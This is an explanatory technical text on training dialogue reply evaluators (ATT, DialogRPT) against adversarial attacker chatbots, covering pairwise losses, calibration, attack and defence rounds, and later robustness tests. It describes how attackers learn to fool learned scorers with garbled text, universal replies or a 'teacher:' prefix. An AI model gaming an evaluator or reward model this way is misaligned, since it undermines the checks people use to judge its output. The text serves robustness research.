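Random and misleading replies teach an evaluator little about grammar because people wrote them all in well-formed sentences. After training on random negatives, DEB accepted 88% of good replies in their original form and 60% of the same replies with their words in reverse order. To teach an evaluator to reject garbled text, a developer has to include some among the negatives.

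Language models have made misleading replies much cheaper to produce. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DRE*, had GPT-4 write good and misleading replies for two other conversation datasets, at a cost of about $1,000. Annotators checked 1,200 of the replies and judged over 98% appropriate. Using the same model for both kinds is sensible, because an evaluator trained on human-written good replies and GPT-4's bad ones could learn to recognise GPT-4's writing instead of bad replies.

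The same study tested GPT-4 as a judge on DailyDialog++, where it rejected 97.4% of the misleading replies but accepted only 80.4% of the good ones. A 66-million-parameter model trained on the dataset rejected 90.3% of the misleading replies and accepted 91.8% of the good ones. So even a judge that is hard to mislead may reject many good replies, and a test made up only of bad replies would not reveal this.

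The negatives also have to match the target. A person wrote "Push up the window", so a model that predicts human origin should give it a high score. Random replies have the same problem, since people wrote those too. For this reason it is cleaner to train a human-vs-machine classifier and a separate human-vs-random classifier than to mix the negatives and call everything "fake". DialogRPT's combined model in the cross-test did mix them, while ATT keeps two separate classifiers. (Some recent classifiers get mismatched examples by shuffling the contexts instead.)

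### The pairwise loss

Gao and colleagues turned the language model DialoGPT into an evaluator by adding a layer that converts its output at the last token into a single number, the raw score h. They then trained the whole network, which has 355 million parameters. Each model took about 70 hours to train on a four-GPU machine. They trained on Reddit posts from 2011 and 2012 and tested on posts from 2013, so no conversation appeared in both sets.

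Gao and colleagues kept the same loss for ATT. For a context x with a human reply y_H and a machine reply y_M, it is

L = −log [ e^h(x, y_H) / (e^h(x, y_H) + e^h(x, y_M)) ]

summed over all the pairs. The fraction is a softmax, which turns the two raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and here it is the probability the model gives to the human reply being the human one. When scoring a single reply, the evaluator converts its raw score to a number between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function,

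s(y | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−h(x, y))

Suppose the human reply has a raw score of 1 and the machine reply has 0. The fraction is 2.718 / 3.718 = 0.731, so the loss is 0.313. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.313. Training pushes the human reply's raw score up and the machine reply's down with equal force, which is proportional to 1 − 0.731 = 0.269 here and shrinks as the human reply's lead grows.

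Some conversations attract better replies than others, and comparing two replies from the same conversation cancels this out. Each pair also needs a negative, because if the loss only rewarded high scores for human replies, an evaluator could satisfy it by giving every reply a high score.

#### Why the scores have no fixed level

The loss depends only on the gap between the two raw scores. Subtracting 7 from both leaves it at 0.313, but has a drastic effect on the final scores:

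| | Raw scores (human, machine) | Loss | Final scores (human, machine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1, 0 | 0.313 | 0.731, 0.500 |
| After subtracting 7 | −6, −7 | 0.313 | 0.0025, 0.0009 |

The shift can be different for every context, as Eisenstein and colleagues noted for reward models trained with the same kind of loss. For a discriminator, it is possible to work out exactly what the loss determines. Given two replies a and b, one human and one from the machine, the probability that a is the human one is

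p_human(a) p_machine(b) / [p_human(a) p_machine(b) + p_human(b) p_machine(a)]

The softmax gives this probability if

h(x, y) = log [p_human(y) / p_machine(y)] + C(x)

where C(x) is any number that depends only on the context. With C(x) = 0, the sigmoid of h is the score of the ideal GAN discriminator described earlier. With C(x) = −7, a reply whose ideal score is 0.25 gets 0.0003 instead, and the loss is exactly the same.

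A real network won't necessarily drift this far, but the loss doesn't prevent it. Drift doesn't affect pairwise accuracy or picking the best of several replies to one message, but it does affect any use of the score on its own, such as rejecting replies below 0.5 or comparing replies from different conversations. The DialogRPT pages describe the scores as how likely a reply is to be human or to belong to its context, but pairwise training doesn't justify reading them as probabilities.

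*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate calibration step for uses that need a real probability, fitting a function that converts raw scores into probabilities that match observed frequencies. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends testing calibration as well as pairwise accuracy on new data.

Another way to fix the level is to label each reply separately during training, as Kannan and Vinyals did, and penalise the evaluator for low scores on human replies and high scores on machine ones. With the usual loss, raw scores of 1 for the human reply and 0 for the machine reply give a loss of 1.01, while −6 and −7 give 6.00, so lowering both scores by the same amount now changes the loss.

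Eisenstein and colleagues kept the pairwise loss and added a small penalty,

η · [h(x, y⁺) + h(x, y⁻)]²

where y⁺ is the better reply, y⁻ is the worse one and η is a small positive number. Scores of 1 and 0 incur a penalty of η, and −6 and −7 incur 169η. Scores of 0.5 and −0.5 have the same gap and no penalty at all. They needed this in order to combine several reward models, since taking the median or minimum of scores is meaningless if each model has its own level.

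The penalty puts zero halfway between the two replies in a pair, which is a natural dividing line between human and machine. It is less useful for quality because both replies might be bad. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, addressed this by letting annotators reject every reply they saw. Their model treats rejection as another option with a raw score fixed at 0, so the probability of choosing reply i is

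e^h(x, yᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ e^h(x, yⱼ))

Two replies with scores of 1 and 0 then imply a 21% chance that the annotator rejects both. Subtracting 7 from each score raises that chance to 99.7%, so the data determine the absolute level of the scores, and a score above 0 means the reply is acceptable.

Rho and Lee tested this by generating film-review text with a given sentiment. Choosing the best of 32 candidates under an ordinary reward model produced more than twice as many unacceptable choices as taking a single candidate. Using the rejection option to decide when to return nothing cut these failures by 70%, but the option requires human labels.

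### Combining two classifiers

ATT scores a reply with both a human-vs-machine classifier (HvM) and a human-vs-random classifier (HvR), each from DialogRPT. The combined score is their geometric mean:

s(y | x) = √[s_HvM(y | x) · s_HvR(y | x)]

Gao and colleagues combine the two classifiers' scores with a geometric mean because a reply then has to do well on both, and a zero from either makes the whole score zero. Suppose a fluent but irrelevant reply gets 0.9 from the human-vs-machine classifier and 0.01 from the human-vs-random classifier. Its combined score is √0.009 ≈ 0.095. An ordinary average would give it 0.455, more than a relevant but mediocre reply that scores 0.3 on both. In the attack rounds, the geometric mean discourages the attacker from using one reply for every context.

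The human-vs-machine classifier is needed just as much. A reply that repeats a line of the conversation is on topic, so the human-vs-random classifier tends to score it highly, and only the human-vs-machine classifier can bring the score down. The downside of relying on both classifiers is that a mistake by either one can give a good reply a low score. For example, a person who changes the subject might also get 0.9 and 0.01.

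The undetermined level also affects the geometric mean. If two replies have human-vs-machine raw scores of 1 and 0, and the classifier's level happens to be 7 higher, their final scores become 0.9997 and 0.9991. This classifier then has almost no influence on which reply wins, even though its training loss is unchanged. If the level is 7 lower, the final scores are 0.0025 and 0.0009, and the same raw-score gap makes a large difference to the product. A developer who combines the classifiers should calibrate each one first, or at least check that both produce a useful range of scores on the same set of replies.

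Both classifiers also started from DialoGPT's weights, so they may share some blind spots, which multiplying their scores can't remove.

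## Training the attacker and running the rounds of attack and defence

ATT starts with three trained models: the human-vs-machine classifier, the human-vs-random classifier, and the chatbot DialoGPT, which becomes the attacker. Each round of training has an attack phase, which trains the attacker to write replies that the evaluator scores highly, and a defence phase, which trains the evaluator to score those replies below human ones.

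### The attack phase

For each context x, the attacker samples n replies, y₁ to yₙ, and the evaluator gives each one the combined score s. The reward for a reply is its score minus the mean score of the n replies:

R(yᵢ) = s(yᵢ | x) − (1/n) Σⱼ s(yⱼ | x)

The policy gradient then adjusts the attacker's weights θ_G to reduce the loss

L(θ_G) = −Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | x, θ_G) · R(yᵢ)

where P is the probability that the attacker would write that reply.

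Suppose the attacker writes four replies, which score 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Subtracting their mean, 0.4, gives rewards of 0.5, 0, −0.2 and −0.3. Now imagine a simplified attacker that can write only these four replies. It stores one number for each reply, and a softmax turns the numbers into probabilities. If all the numbers start at 0 and the learning rate is 1, one policy gradient step adds each reply's reward to its number.

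| Reply | Score | Reward | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.392 |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.238 |
| C | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.250 | 0.195 |
| D | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.250 | 0.176 |

The attacker's expected score rises from 0.40 to 0.50. Reply B becomes slightly less probable even though its reward is 0, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and A gained more than C and D lost.

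A real attacker generates one token at a time, so log P(y | x) is a sum with one term per token, and the update multiplies each term by the same reward. If a stray asterisk earned a twelve-token reply its high score, the update also makes the other eleven tokens more probable. The attacker needs many samples to learn which tokens raise the score.

Subtracting the mean makes the step less noisy. Without it, all four rewards would be positive, and the step would push up the probability of even the reply that scored 0.1, just because the attacker sampled it. The attacker would still eventually learn to favour the higher-scoring replies, but it would need more samples. Gao and colleagues don't give a value for n, but it has to be at least 2, because with a single reply the mean equals the score and the reward is always 0.

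The loss has no term that keeps the attacker close to ordinary language, because an attacker meant to find an evaluator's flaws should be free to write nonsense. Yan and colleagues did add such a term, to stop their translation systems from degenerating.

The attack phase ends when the evaluator's pairwise accuracy on validation conversations drops below a threshold, c_low, or when the attacker has trained for N_G steps. Stopping at c_low saves time and keeps some variety in the attacker's output, since an attacker that keeps training tends to concentrate on whichever reply scores best.

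### The defence phase

The attacker now writes replies to many contexts. The developer pairs each reply with the human reply to the same context and trains the human-vs-machine classifier on the pairs, using the pairwise loss from its original training.

The human-vs-random classifier seems to stay fixed throughout, since the paper describes it only as pretrained. That makes sense, because it checks whether a reply belongs to the conversation, and many of the attacker's replies do.

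This phase ends after N_D steps, or once the evaluator's validation accuracy is above a second threshold, c_hi, on the replies from every round so far, including the latest.

The whole procedure is as follows:

1. Have DialoGPT reply to the training contexts before any attack training, and store the replies as dataset A⁽⁰⁾.
2. At the start of round t, set the attacker's weights back to DialoGPT's.
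3. Train the attacker with the policy gradient until the evaluator's accuracy falls below c_low or N_G steps have passed. Record the accuracy.
4. Sample replies from the trained attacker at several temperatures, and store them as dataset A⁽ᵗ⁾.
5. Train the human-vs-machine classifier on A⁽⁰⁾ to A⁽ᵗ⁾ until its accuracy is above c_hi on all of them or N_D steps have passed.
6. Go back to step 2, unless the accuracy recorded in step 3 has stayed above c_hi for the last m rounds.

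Gao and colleagues state the stopping rule in step 6 but don't specify when to measure the accuracy. Step 3 is almost certainly the right place. They write in the introduction that training ends when the generator can no longer push accuracy below a threshold, and their learning curves show accuracy after the attack phase. Measuring it after the defence phase would make little sense, because that phase normally continues until accuracy is above c_hi.

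### Choosing the thresholds and step limits

The paper gives no values for c_low, c_hi, N_G, N_D or m and leaves the training settings to the accompanying code. Other published material gives some idea of reasonable values. Microsoft Research's *DialogRPT* repository lists the settings for the two classifiers that ATT starts from, and other researchers later reported how long they trained attackers against ATT.

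| Setting | What it controls | Available guidance |
|---|---|---|
| c_low | Accuracy at which an attack has succeeded | 0.5, or chance, is a natural first choice |
| c_hi | Accuracy at which a defence has succeeded | Probably 0.75 or a little lower |
| N_G | Maximum attacker steps per round | 7,500 updates were enough in *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems* |
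| N_D | Maximum evaluator steps per round | None; it should grow with the number of datasets |
| m | Successful rounds needed to stop | None |
| Batch size and learning rate | Size of each training step | 256 and 0.00003 for the original classifiers |
| Validation set | Precision of the accuracy figures | 1,024 samples for the original classifiers |

The estimate for c_hi comes from Gao and colleagues, who remarked that accuracy staying above 0.75 showed their stopping rule was satisfied. The 7,500 updates are only a rough guide to N_G, because those attackers started from another chatbot, BlenderBot, and used a different form of policy gradient. Pilot runs had shown that 7,500 updates were enough for an attacker to settle on a degenerate strategy.

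N_G matters more than the other settings because it determines how much meeting the stopping rule shows about the evaluator's robustness. If N_G is 50, the attacker will hardly change in each phase, and the evaluator will soon pass m rounds in a row without having become robust. When training stops, the developer knows only that attackers starting from DialoGPT failed within N_G steps.

The size of the validation set also matters. With 1,024 pairs and a true accuracy of 0.77, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 0.013. After round 30, the evaluator has to pass on 31 datasets. If its true accuracy is 0.77 on each and c_hi is 0.75, it has about a 13% chance of passing on all 31 at once, assuming the errors are independent. With 10,000 pairs per dataset, it would nearly always pass.

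The original classifiers read at most 50 tokens and drop the earliest ones from longer inputs. If an implementation applies this limit to the context and reply together, a long enough reply pushes the context out of the evaluator's input. Capping the length of the attacker's replies prevents this.

#### Attacks that stall because of the score's level

The pairwise loss does not fix the absolute level of the raw scores, which can make an evaluator look more robust than it is. Suppose four replies have raw scores of 2, 0, −1 and −2. The sigmoid converts these to 0.88, 0.50, 0.27 and 0.12, and the best reply gets a reward of 0.44. If the raw scores all drift down by 7, the ranking and the pairwise loss stay the same, but the sigmoid scores all fall below 0.01 and the best reply's reward falls to 0.005. With plain gradient descent, the attacker then learns more than 90 times more slowly, so it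 may run out of steps before it finds anything.

*Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems* reports such low scores for the released ATT evaluator, which gave human replies a mean score of 0.0006 on DailyDialog, a dataset of everyday conversations. Optimisers that rescale their steps, such as Adam, reduce the problem, as does dividing the rewards by their standard deviation or computing them from the raw scores.

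### How ATT differs from a GAN

Because Gao and colleagues wanted a better discriminator, not a better generator, they changed the GAN procedure in two ways.

#### Resetting the attacker

ATT resets the attacker to DialoGPT at the start of every attack phase, whereas a GAN's generator keeps its weights from one round to the next.

In the early rounds, the evaluator has been trained on almost no garbled text, so attackers often end up producing garbled replies that score well. The defence phase then trains the evaluator to reject them. If the same attacker continued, it would have to return to fluent English, which is difficult because the policy gradient can only reward replies that the attacker samples. If one in 100,000 of its replies is now fluent, an attack phase with 40,000 samples will probably include none. Training then can't reinforce fluent replies, even though they would score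 better, and the attacker shifts to another kind of garbled text.

An attacker that starts from DialoGPT writes fluent replies from the first step. Once the evaluator rejects the easy garbled attacks, the attacker can look for flaws in how it scores replies that are closer to human ones, which a developer would most like the evaluator to judge correctly.

Because the attacker is reset to DialoGPT each round, it is never more than N_G steps away from DialoGPT, and the evaluator is never trained against attacks that take longer to find. A developer could address this by raising N_G in later rounds, or by occasionally letting an attacker continue from its previous weights as an extra opponent.

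#### Keeping the samples from earlier rounds

A GAN's discriminator trains on the latest generator's output. Nothing in its loss preserves what it learned about earlier output, so it can start accepting old samples again as its weights change to fit new ones. This does little harm if the generator is the product, because the latest generator no longer produces those samples. But an evaluator has to keep rejecting old attacks, since anyone can start again from DialoGPT and find them.

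In ATT, the evaluator trains on all the datasets, which in round 2 are DialoGPT's ordinary replies and the attacks from rounds 1 and 2. This phase ends only when accuracy is above c_hi on each dataset separately, so a high average isn't enough if one attack still works.

The datasets accumulate, though. If each gets an equal share of the training batches, a batch of 256 pairs in round 30 contains only about eight from the newest attack. Gao and colleagues don't say how they mixed the datasets. It would be sensible to give a larger share to datasets on which accuracy is still below c_hi.

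Gao and colleagues say that resetting the attacker worked better than continuing with the previous one, but they give no figures for the reset alone. Their GAN comparison leaves out both the reset and the old samples, so it can't show how much each contributes.

### Why attackers collapse to a universal response

When Gao and colleagues used the human-vs-machine classifier alone, the attacker tended to write much the same reply whatever the context. A fixed reply is much easier to learn by policy gradient, because the attacker uses the same weights for every conversation. If the reply scores 0.9 everywhere, every context in every batch makes it more probable. A reply that fits only one conversation might score 0.95 there, but it gets this reward only when that conversation comes up and the attacker happens to write it.

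Repeating the same reply is also hard to unlearn. If all four samples for a context are the same reply and each scores 0.9, the mean is 0.9 and all four rewards are 0. The attacker then stops changing, even if a better reply exists.

This is bad for the defence too, because ten thousand copies of one reply contain hardly more information than a single copy. The classifier can learn to reject that string, perhaps from one unusual word, and the next attacker finds another. Many rounds could pass this way without making the evaluator much more robust.

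#### The human-vs-random term

ATT's main remedy is to include the human-vs-random classifier in the reward. A fixed reply is usually no more relevant to the current conversation than a randomly chosen one, so this classifier tends to give it a low score. The attacker therefore gets a higher reward by responding to the context.

This doesn't rule out universal responses. "Me too!" fits many conversations, and the human-vs-random classifier is itself a learned evaluator that an attacker can fool. If that classifier stays fixed, a string that fools it will work for every later attacker, and only the human-vs-machine classifier can learn to reject the string.

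The extra term also adds a difficulty for the evaluator. A model trained only on random negatives scored DialoGPT's replies higher than human ones in most pairs, so the human-vs-machine classifier has to outweigh a term that often favours the machine's reply.

#### Varying the temperature

The other remedy is to vary how the attacker picks its tokens. A language model gives each possible next token a raw score z, and the temperature T determines how strongly the choice favours the high-scoring ones:

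P(token i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Gao and colleagues draw T at random from 0.3, 1, 10 and 100. For four tokens with raw scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are:

| Temperature | First token | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.964 | 0.034 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.644 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.032 |
| 10 | 0.289 | 0.261 | 0.236 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.254 | 0.251 | 0.249 | 0.246 |

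At a sampling temperature of 0.3, the attacker nearly always writes its most probable reply. At 100, it samples almost evenly, so even an attacker that has collapsed to one reply produces varied text.

The higher temperatures are extreme for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which is what DialoGPT has. If the best token's raw score is 10 above a typical token's, the best token is about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen at a temperature of 1, but only 2.7 times as likely at 10 and 1.1 times as likely at 100. At 10 or 100, DialoGPT would therefore write something close to random tokens. A common way to avoid this is top-k decoding, which allows only the k most probable tokens at each step, but the paper doesn't mention whether ATT used it. Without it, around half of the stored attacks would be word salad, which would teach the evaluator to reject word salad but very little about subtler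 faults.

There is good evidence that the decoding method matters. Microsoft Research trained the original human-vs-machine classifier on replies that DialoGPT wrote with top-k decoding, and lists an expected accuracy of about 0.98 on Reddit. When Gao and colleagues tested their supervised classifier for the ATT paper, it scored 0.807 against DialoGPT replies made by always taking the most probable token, and 0.458 against sampled replies. The test data probably differed in other ways too, but a classifier can evidently do very well against a chatbot at one decoding setting and worse than chance at another.

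Random temperatures are easy to use when generating samples for the defence phase. In the attack phase, they make the policy gradient only approximately correct, because the sampled replies no longer follow the probabilities P in the loss.

### The learning curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the evaluator's accuracy at the end of each attack phase, when it should be lowest, and showed the range of accuracies over the datasets from all earlier rounds. They compared ATT with two reduced versions. The GAN version neither reset the attacker nor kept old samples, and the non-diverse version left out the measures against universal responses.

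ATT's accuracy rose gradually and stayed above 0.75 after about 30 rounds. The GAN version's accuracy varied widely throughout. It was high against the latest attacker but fell below 0.5 against some earlier ones, which is consistent with forgetting. The non-diverse version also fell below 0.5, because each new attacker could easily find another reply that worked in any dialogue.

The paper also reports each evaluator's accuracy against the adversarially trained attacker that gave it the most trouble:

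| Evaluator | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|
| ATT | 0.853 |
| Supervised classifier, no attack rounds | 0.518 |
| GAN version | 0.410 |
| Non-diverse version | 0.350 |

Both reduced versions did worse than the classifier that had never been through an attack round. Adversarial training without these measures can apparently leave an evaluator easier to fool than no adversarial training. But the paper doesn't specify whether all four evaluators faced the same attackers, so the exact differences may not mean much.

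These results are good evidence that ATT's evaluator learned to resist the attackers it trained against and retained that resistance, but weaker evidence about new attackers. The range in the plot covers different datasets within a training run, not repeated runs, so it doesn't show whether a second run would also have settled after 30 rounds. An accuracy of 0.75 means that one attacker reply in four still outscores the human reply to the same context.

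### Did the attacker's replies become more human?

Gao and colleagues argue that a good evaluator should fail only on replies that are close to human ones, so the attackers' writing should improve over the rounds. They print one reply to "Why does anything exist?" from round 5 and one from round 40.

The round-5 reply, the pseudo-biblical one about Jesus's brother, ends "thou shalt thank him over zeth thou thirstin", which includes two words that don't exist. The reply has no clear connection to the question.

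The round-40 attacker generated "Man, as an Buddhist, that answer is, in fact, no." It continued with "Inside out there is nothing" and ended with "Edits up."

The later reply sounds more human. All its words are real, it has only one obvious grammatical mistake, and it opens the way a casual online comment might. It is also on topic, since a Buddhist could well answer a question about existence by talking about nothingness. But "no" doesn't answer a "why" question, and "Edits up" makes no sense here. It may be a leftover from Reddit, where people often note that they have edited a comment. Most readers would notice something wrong, and would probably prefer DialoGPT's reply from before any attack training, "Seems like a good debate topic."

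Both attackers started from the same DialoGPT weights, so the difference between them can't come from skill the attacker built up over 40 rounds. The evaluator may have learned to reject garbled text, which forced the later attacker to try something closer to normal English. Or the later attacker may have made little progress and so stayed close to DialoGPT, which was already fluent. A stronger evaluator would produce either result, but so would an evaluator whose scores had fallen so low that the rewards nearly vanished.

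Two replies selected for the paper are weak evidence, and people did not rate the attackers' output. A developer can get better evidence by mixing a few hundred random replies from each round and asking people to rate them without knowing which round they came from. Other researchers later trained new attackers against the released evaluator, and these still ended up producing garbled replies on two of three datasets, so the evaluator had not learned to reject garbled text in general.

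### Data, model size and compute

Like the original classifiers, ATT was trained on Reddit conversations from a third-party archive. Microsoft Research notes that the archive has since disappeared from its server and the data extraction code no longer works. Anyone repeating the work needs another source of human conversations and should retrain both classifiers on it before starting the rounds. Otherwise, the human-vs-machine classifier may learn to distinguish Reddit text from text in the new source, instead of human responses from machine ones.

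The generator and discriminator have about 700 million parameters, which is probably their combined total. Microsoft's *DialoGPT* page lists versions with 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, and the classifiers started from the medium one. The human-vs-random classifier would add about 350 million more, but it is fixed, so it needs far less memory than a network in training.

Training took about 48 hours on a single P100, a data-centre graphics processor released in 2016. The rounds took little compute compared with training the original classifiers.

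ATT's attackers probably had far fewer updates than the ones that broke it in 2022. ATT ran at least 40 rounds in 48 hours, so a round took 72 minutes or less on average, including the defence phase. Fitting 7,500 attacker updates into that time would leave less than 0.6 seconds for each one, during which the attacker would have to generate several replies token by token, get them scored by two classifiers, and adjust its weights. The 2022 researchers also ran each attack ten times and kept the most successful run, whereas ATT trains one attacker per round. With faster hardware, a developer can run longer attack phases and train several attackers per round, starting from different random seeds.

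### Common problems

Gao and colleagues observed the first three problems in the table themselves. The others follow from the equations and the stopping rule.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker gives nearly the same reply to every context | A universal response fools the human-vs-machine classifier | Include the human-vs-random score in the reward and check that it varies; sample at several temperatures |
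| Accuracy falls on attacks from earlier rounds | The evaluator is forgetting them | Train on all stored datasets, with a larger share for those below c_hi |
| Attackers still write garbled text after many rounds | Each attacker continues from the previous one | Reset to DialoGPT before every attack phase |
| Accuracy hardly drops during attacks, even in early rounds | N_G is too small, or the scores are so low that the rewards vanish | Train one attacker for much longer; rescale the rewards |
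| The defence phase runs out of steps | The newest attack makes up too little of each batch, or its replies are close to human ones | Increase its share and N_D; have people read the replies |
| Accuracy hovers around c_hi and training never stops | The validation sets are too small for the number of datasets | Use several thousand pairs per dataset |

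## Testing the trained evaluator on unseen generators, fresh attacks and human ratings

ATT's training stops once attackers that start from DialoGPT keep failing on Reddit conversations. A developer will want to use the evaluator on other chatbots and conversations, and against optimisers that search for high scores in other ways. Some tests take almost no computing time or money, because the developer already knows what a good evaluator would do. Training a new attacker takes far more computing time, and human ratings take money. It makes sense to run the simpler tests first and fix any problems they reveal before training new attackers or collecting ratings.

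### Checks with known answers

Li and colleagues measured chatbots by adversarial success, which is how often a chatbot's dialogues fool an evaluator trained to distinguish human dialogues from machine ones. It equals 1 minus the evaluator's accuracy, so a chatbot that nobody can tell from a person gets 0.5. But the evaluator may be fooled only because it is weak, since random guessing also gives every chatbot 0.5.

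To find out how weak theirs was, they gave it four tasks for which they could work out what a perfect evaluator would do.

| Dialogues labelled "human" | Dialogues labelled "machine" | Correct adversarial success |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Also human | 0.5 |
| Machine | Also machine | 0.5 |
| Human | Random utterances strung together | 0 |
| Human | Human, but with the reply replaced by the utterance that came after it | 0 |

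The evaluator reliability error is the average distance from these correct values. If a₁ to a₄ are the adversarial successes measured on the four tasks, in the order of the table, it is

ERE = (|a₁ − 0.5| + |a₂ − 0.5| + a₃ + a₄) / 4

An evaluator that guesses at random scores 0.5 on every task, so its error is (0 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.25. Li and colleagues' evaluators had errors not far below this. One based only on which words occurred had an error of 0.232. A neural network that processed each utterance and then the sequence of utterances had an error of 0.193, and adding word features and reply probabilities to that network reduced the error to 0.152. They used the 0.193 version for their main results because it was simpler to train as a single system. If all of its error came from the two tasks with a correct value of 0, it got about 39% of those cases wrong.

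No evaluator can beat chance on tasks with the same kind of dialogue under both labels, so these tasks are of little use for measuring skill, but they help find mistakes in the experiment. For example, an accuracy well above 50% would suggest that some test dialogues had leaked into the training data.

A developer testing ATT should run the other two tasks on each classifier separately. People wrote all the text in both tasks, so the human-vs-machine classifier has no basis for scoring the true reply higher, and only the human-vs-random classifier should be able to identify it. The task with the skipped utterance is harder because the replacement stays on topic.

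None of the four tasks compares machine replies with human ones, so Li and colleagues added their check against randomly picked human replies. The check changed the ranking of some fairly similar systems, as well as that of the generator that drew its words at random. One decoding method that penalised common replies had an adversarial success of 0.090, compared with 0.080 for one of their adversarially trained generators. But a classifier could tell the decoding method's replies from random ones only 88% of the time, compared with 94.5% for the trained generator, so part of the method's lead probably came from irrelevant replies.

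#### Bad replies made by rule

Another easy test is to generate bad replies automatically and count how often they outscore the human reply. *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems* (Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe, 2025) generated up to 20 such replies for each of 160 conversations. Some were stock phrases like "I don't know", some repeated the conversation, and others were the human reply with its grammar broken or with a speaker label such as "teacher:" in front. The paper included the labels because earlier work had found that adding "teacher:" raised the scores of DialogRPT, the family of models that ATT's classifiers come from.

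The conversations came from DailyDialog and from Topical-Chat, where speakers discuss facts they have been given. UniEval, an evaluator with about 800 million parameters, failed on 76% of the replies that repeated the context in DailyDialog but only 4% in Topical-Chat. A developer who tested it only on Topical-Chat would have missed the flaw.

They also tried two ways of getting scores from a 2024 version of GPT-4o. One asked for a whole number from 1 to 5, and the other averaged the five numbers, weighted by the probability the model gave each. The whole-number scores correlated slightly better with human ratings on DailyDialog (0.562 versus 0.526). But they failed on 10% of the bad replies, compared with 3% for the averaged scores. Part of this difference came from ties, which are common with whole numbers and count as failures here. Ties have little effect on a report of a chatbot's average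 quality, but they matter when a system has to pick one reply.

*Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022) recommends that paraphrases of a reply get similar scores. Checking this as well guards against an evaluator that passes the other tests by giving low scores to anything unusual.

All these tests cover only the faults that somebody thought of, so passing them is a minimum requirement. An evaluator can reject every stock phrase on the list and still accept others.

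### Generators the evaluator has not seen

Gao and colleagues tested ATT on six sources of replies. DialoGPT and the adversarially trained attackers were the kinds of generator it had trained against. It had not trained against GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, or a "parrot" program that copies a turn from the conversation. "Greedy" replies take the most probable token at every step, while "sampled" ones draw tokens according to their probabilities. The other columns are the supervised classifier and the two reduced versions of ATT, the GAN version and the non-diverse one.

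| Source of replies | ATT | Supervised | GAN version | Non-diverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot | 0.967 | 0.977 | 0.816 | 0.550 |
| DialoGPT, greedy | 0.877 | 0.807 | 0.544 | 0.632 |
| DialoGPT, sampled | 0.695 | 0.458 | 0.482 | 0.597 |
| Adversarial attacker, worst case | 0.853 | 0.518 | 0.410 | 0.350 |
| GPT-3, greedy | 0.857 | 0.699 | 0.780 | 0.732 |
| GPT-3, sampled | 0.626 | 0.460 | 0.589 | 0.546 |
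| Average | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

(The averages are not in the paper.)

The paper reports these figures as accuracies but does not define the term. They could be the share of pairs ranked correctly, or the share of single replies that fall on the correct side of a cut-off such as 0.5. The two can differ widely because the pairwise loss does not fix the level of the scores. Pairwise accuracy is more likely, since the training loss compares pairs and Gao and colleagues had used that measure for DialogRPT. If so, the table does not show whether a reply's score is informative without another reply's score to compare it with.

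ATT averaged 0.81, against 0.65 for the supervised classifier. Part of this large improvement comes from the worst-case attackers, which belong to the family that ATT trained on. The GPT-3 results are better evidence that the training generalizes, because ATT had never trained on GPT-3's output and still beat the supervised classifier by about 0.16 on both kinds of GPT-3 reply.

Even so, ATT reached only 0.626 on sampled GPT-3 replies. Read as a pairwise comparison, this means it scored the machine's reply above the human's 37% of the time. This could be a weakness of ATT, or GPT-3's replies may have been hard to tell from those of Reddit users. Having people judge the same pairs would have shown which. If they had got 65% right, ATT would have had little room to improve, but if they had got 90% right, it would have been missing obvious differences.

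All four evaluators did better on greedy replies than on sampled ones from the same generator. Greedy replies are often stock phrases, such as GPT-3's "I don't know." in answer to "Why does anything exist?", and repeated phrases are easy to learn. Developers should therefore report results for each decoding method, because an accuracy of 0.86 on a chatbot's greedy replies may not hold if the deployed version samples.

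ATT was also more accurate against the worst of its adversarial attackers (0.853) than against DialoGPT's ordinary sampled replies (0.695), even though the attackers were supposed to be harder opponents. The attackers' replies probably shared oddities that ATT had learned to recognise and that were less common in ordinary samples, which fits the garbled examples in the paper. An evaluator can therefore be highly accurate against trained attackers but mediocre against a normal chatbot.

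On copied context, ATT scored 0.967, slightly worse than the supervised classifier's 0.977. Gao and colleagues don't give the number of test pairs, so the difference may be noise. It could also come from the human-vs-random classifier, which tends to score copied text highly.

### A fresh attack on the finished evaluator

None of the tests so far use replies optimised against the finished evaluator. In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems* (2022), Jan Deriu and three colleagues trained new attackers against six evaluators, including the released version of ATT.

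#### The evaluators under attack

Three of the six came from Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *USR*. All of them use the language model RoBERTa, with further training on conversations from the dataset in question:

- The masked-word score hides each word of the reply in turn and measures how probable RoBERTa finds the hidden word, given the conversation and the rest of the reply.
- The retrieval score is the probability that the reply is the true one and not a random one, which makes it a human-vs-random classifier.
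- The combined score feeds such scores into a regression that Mehri and Eskenazi fitted to human ratings of overall quality.

MAUDE, from *Learning an Unreferenced Metric for Online Dialogue Evaluation* (2020), adds a recurrent network that models how one utterance follows another. It learns by contrasting real replies with wrong ones. According to *FineD-Eval* (2022), it was trained on ConvAI2, a collection based on PersonaChat. The MAUDE paper suggested using the metric's scores to train better chatbots, which is what this attack did. The Blender score measures how probable a reply is under the chatbot BlenderBot.

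#### How the attack worked

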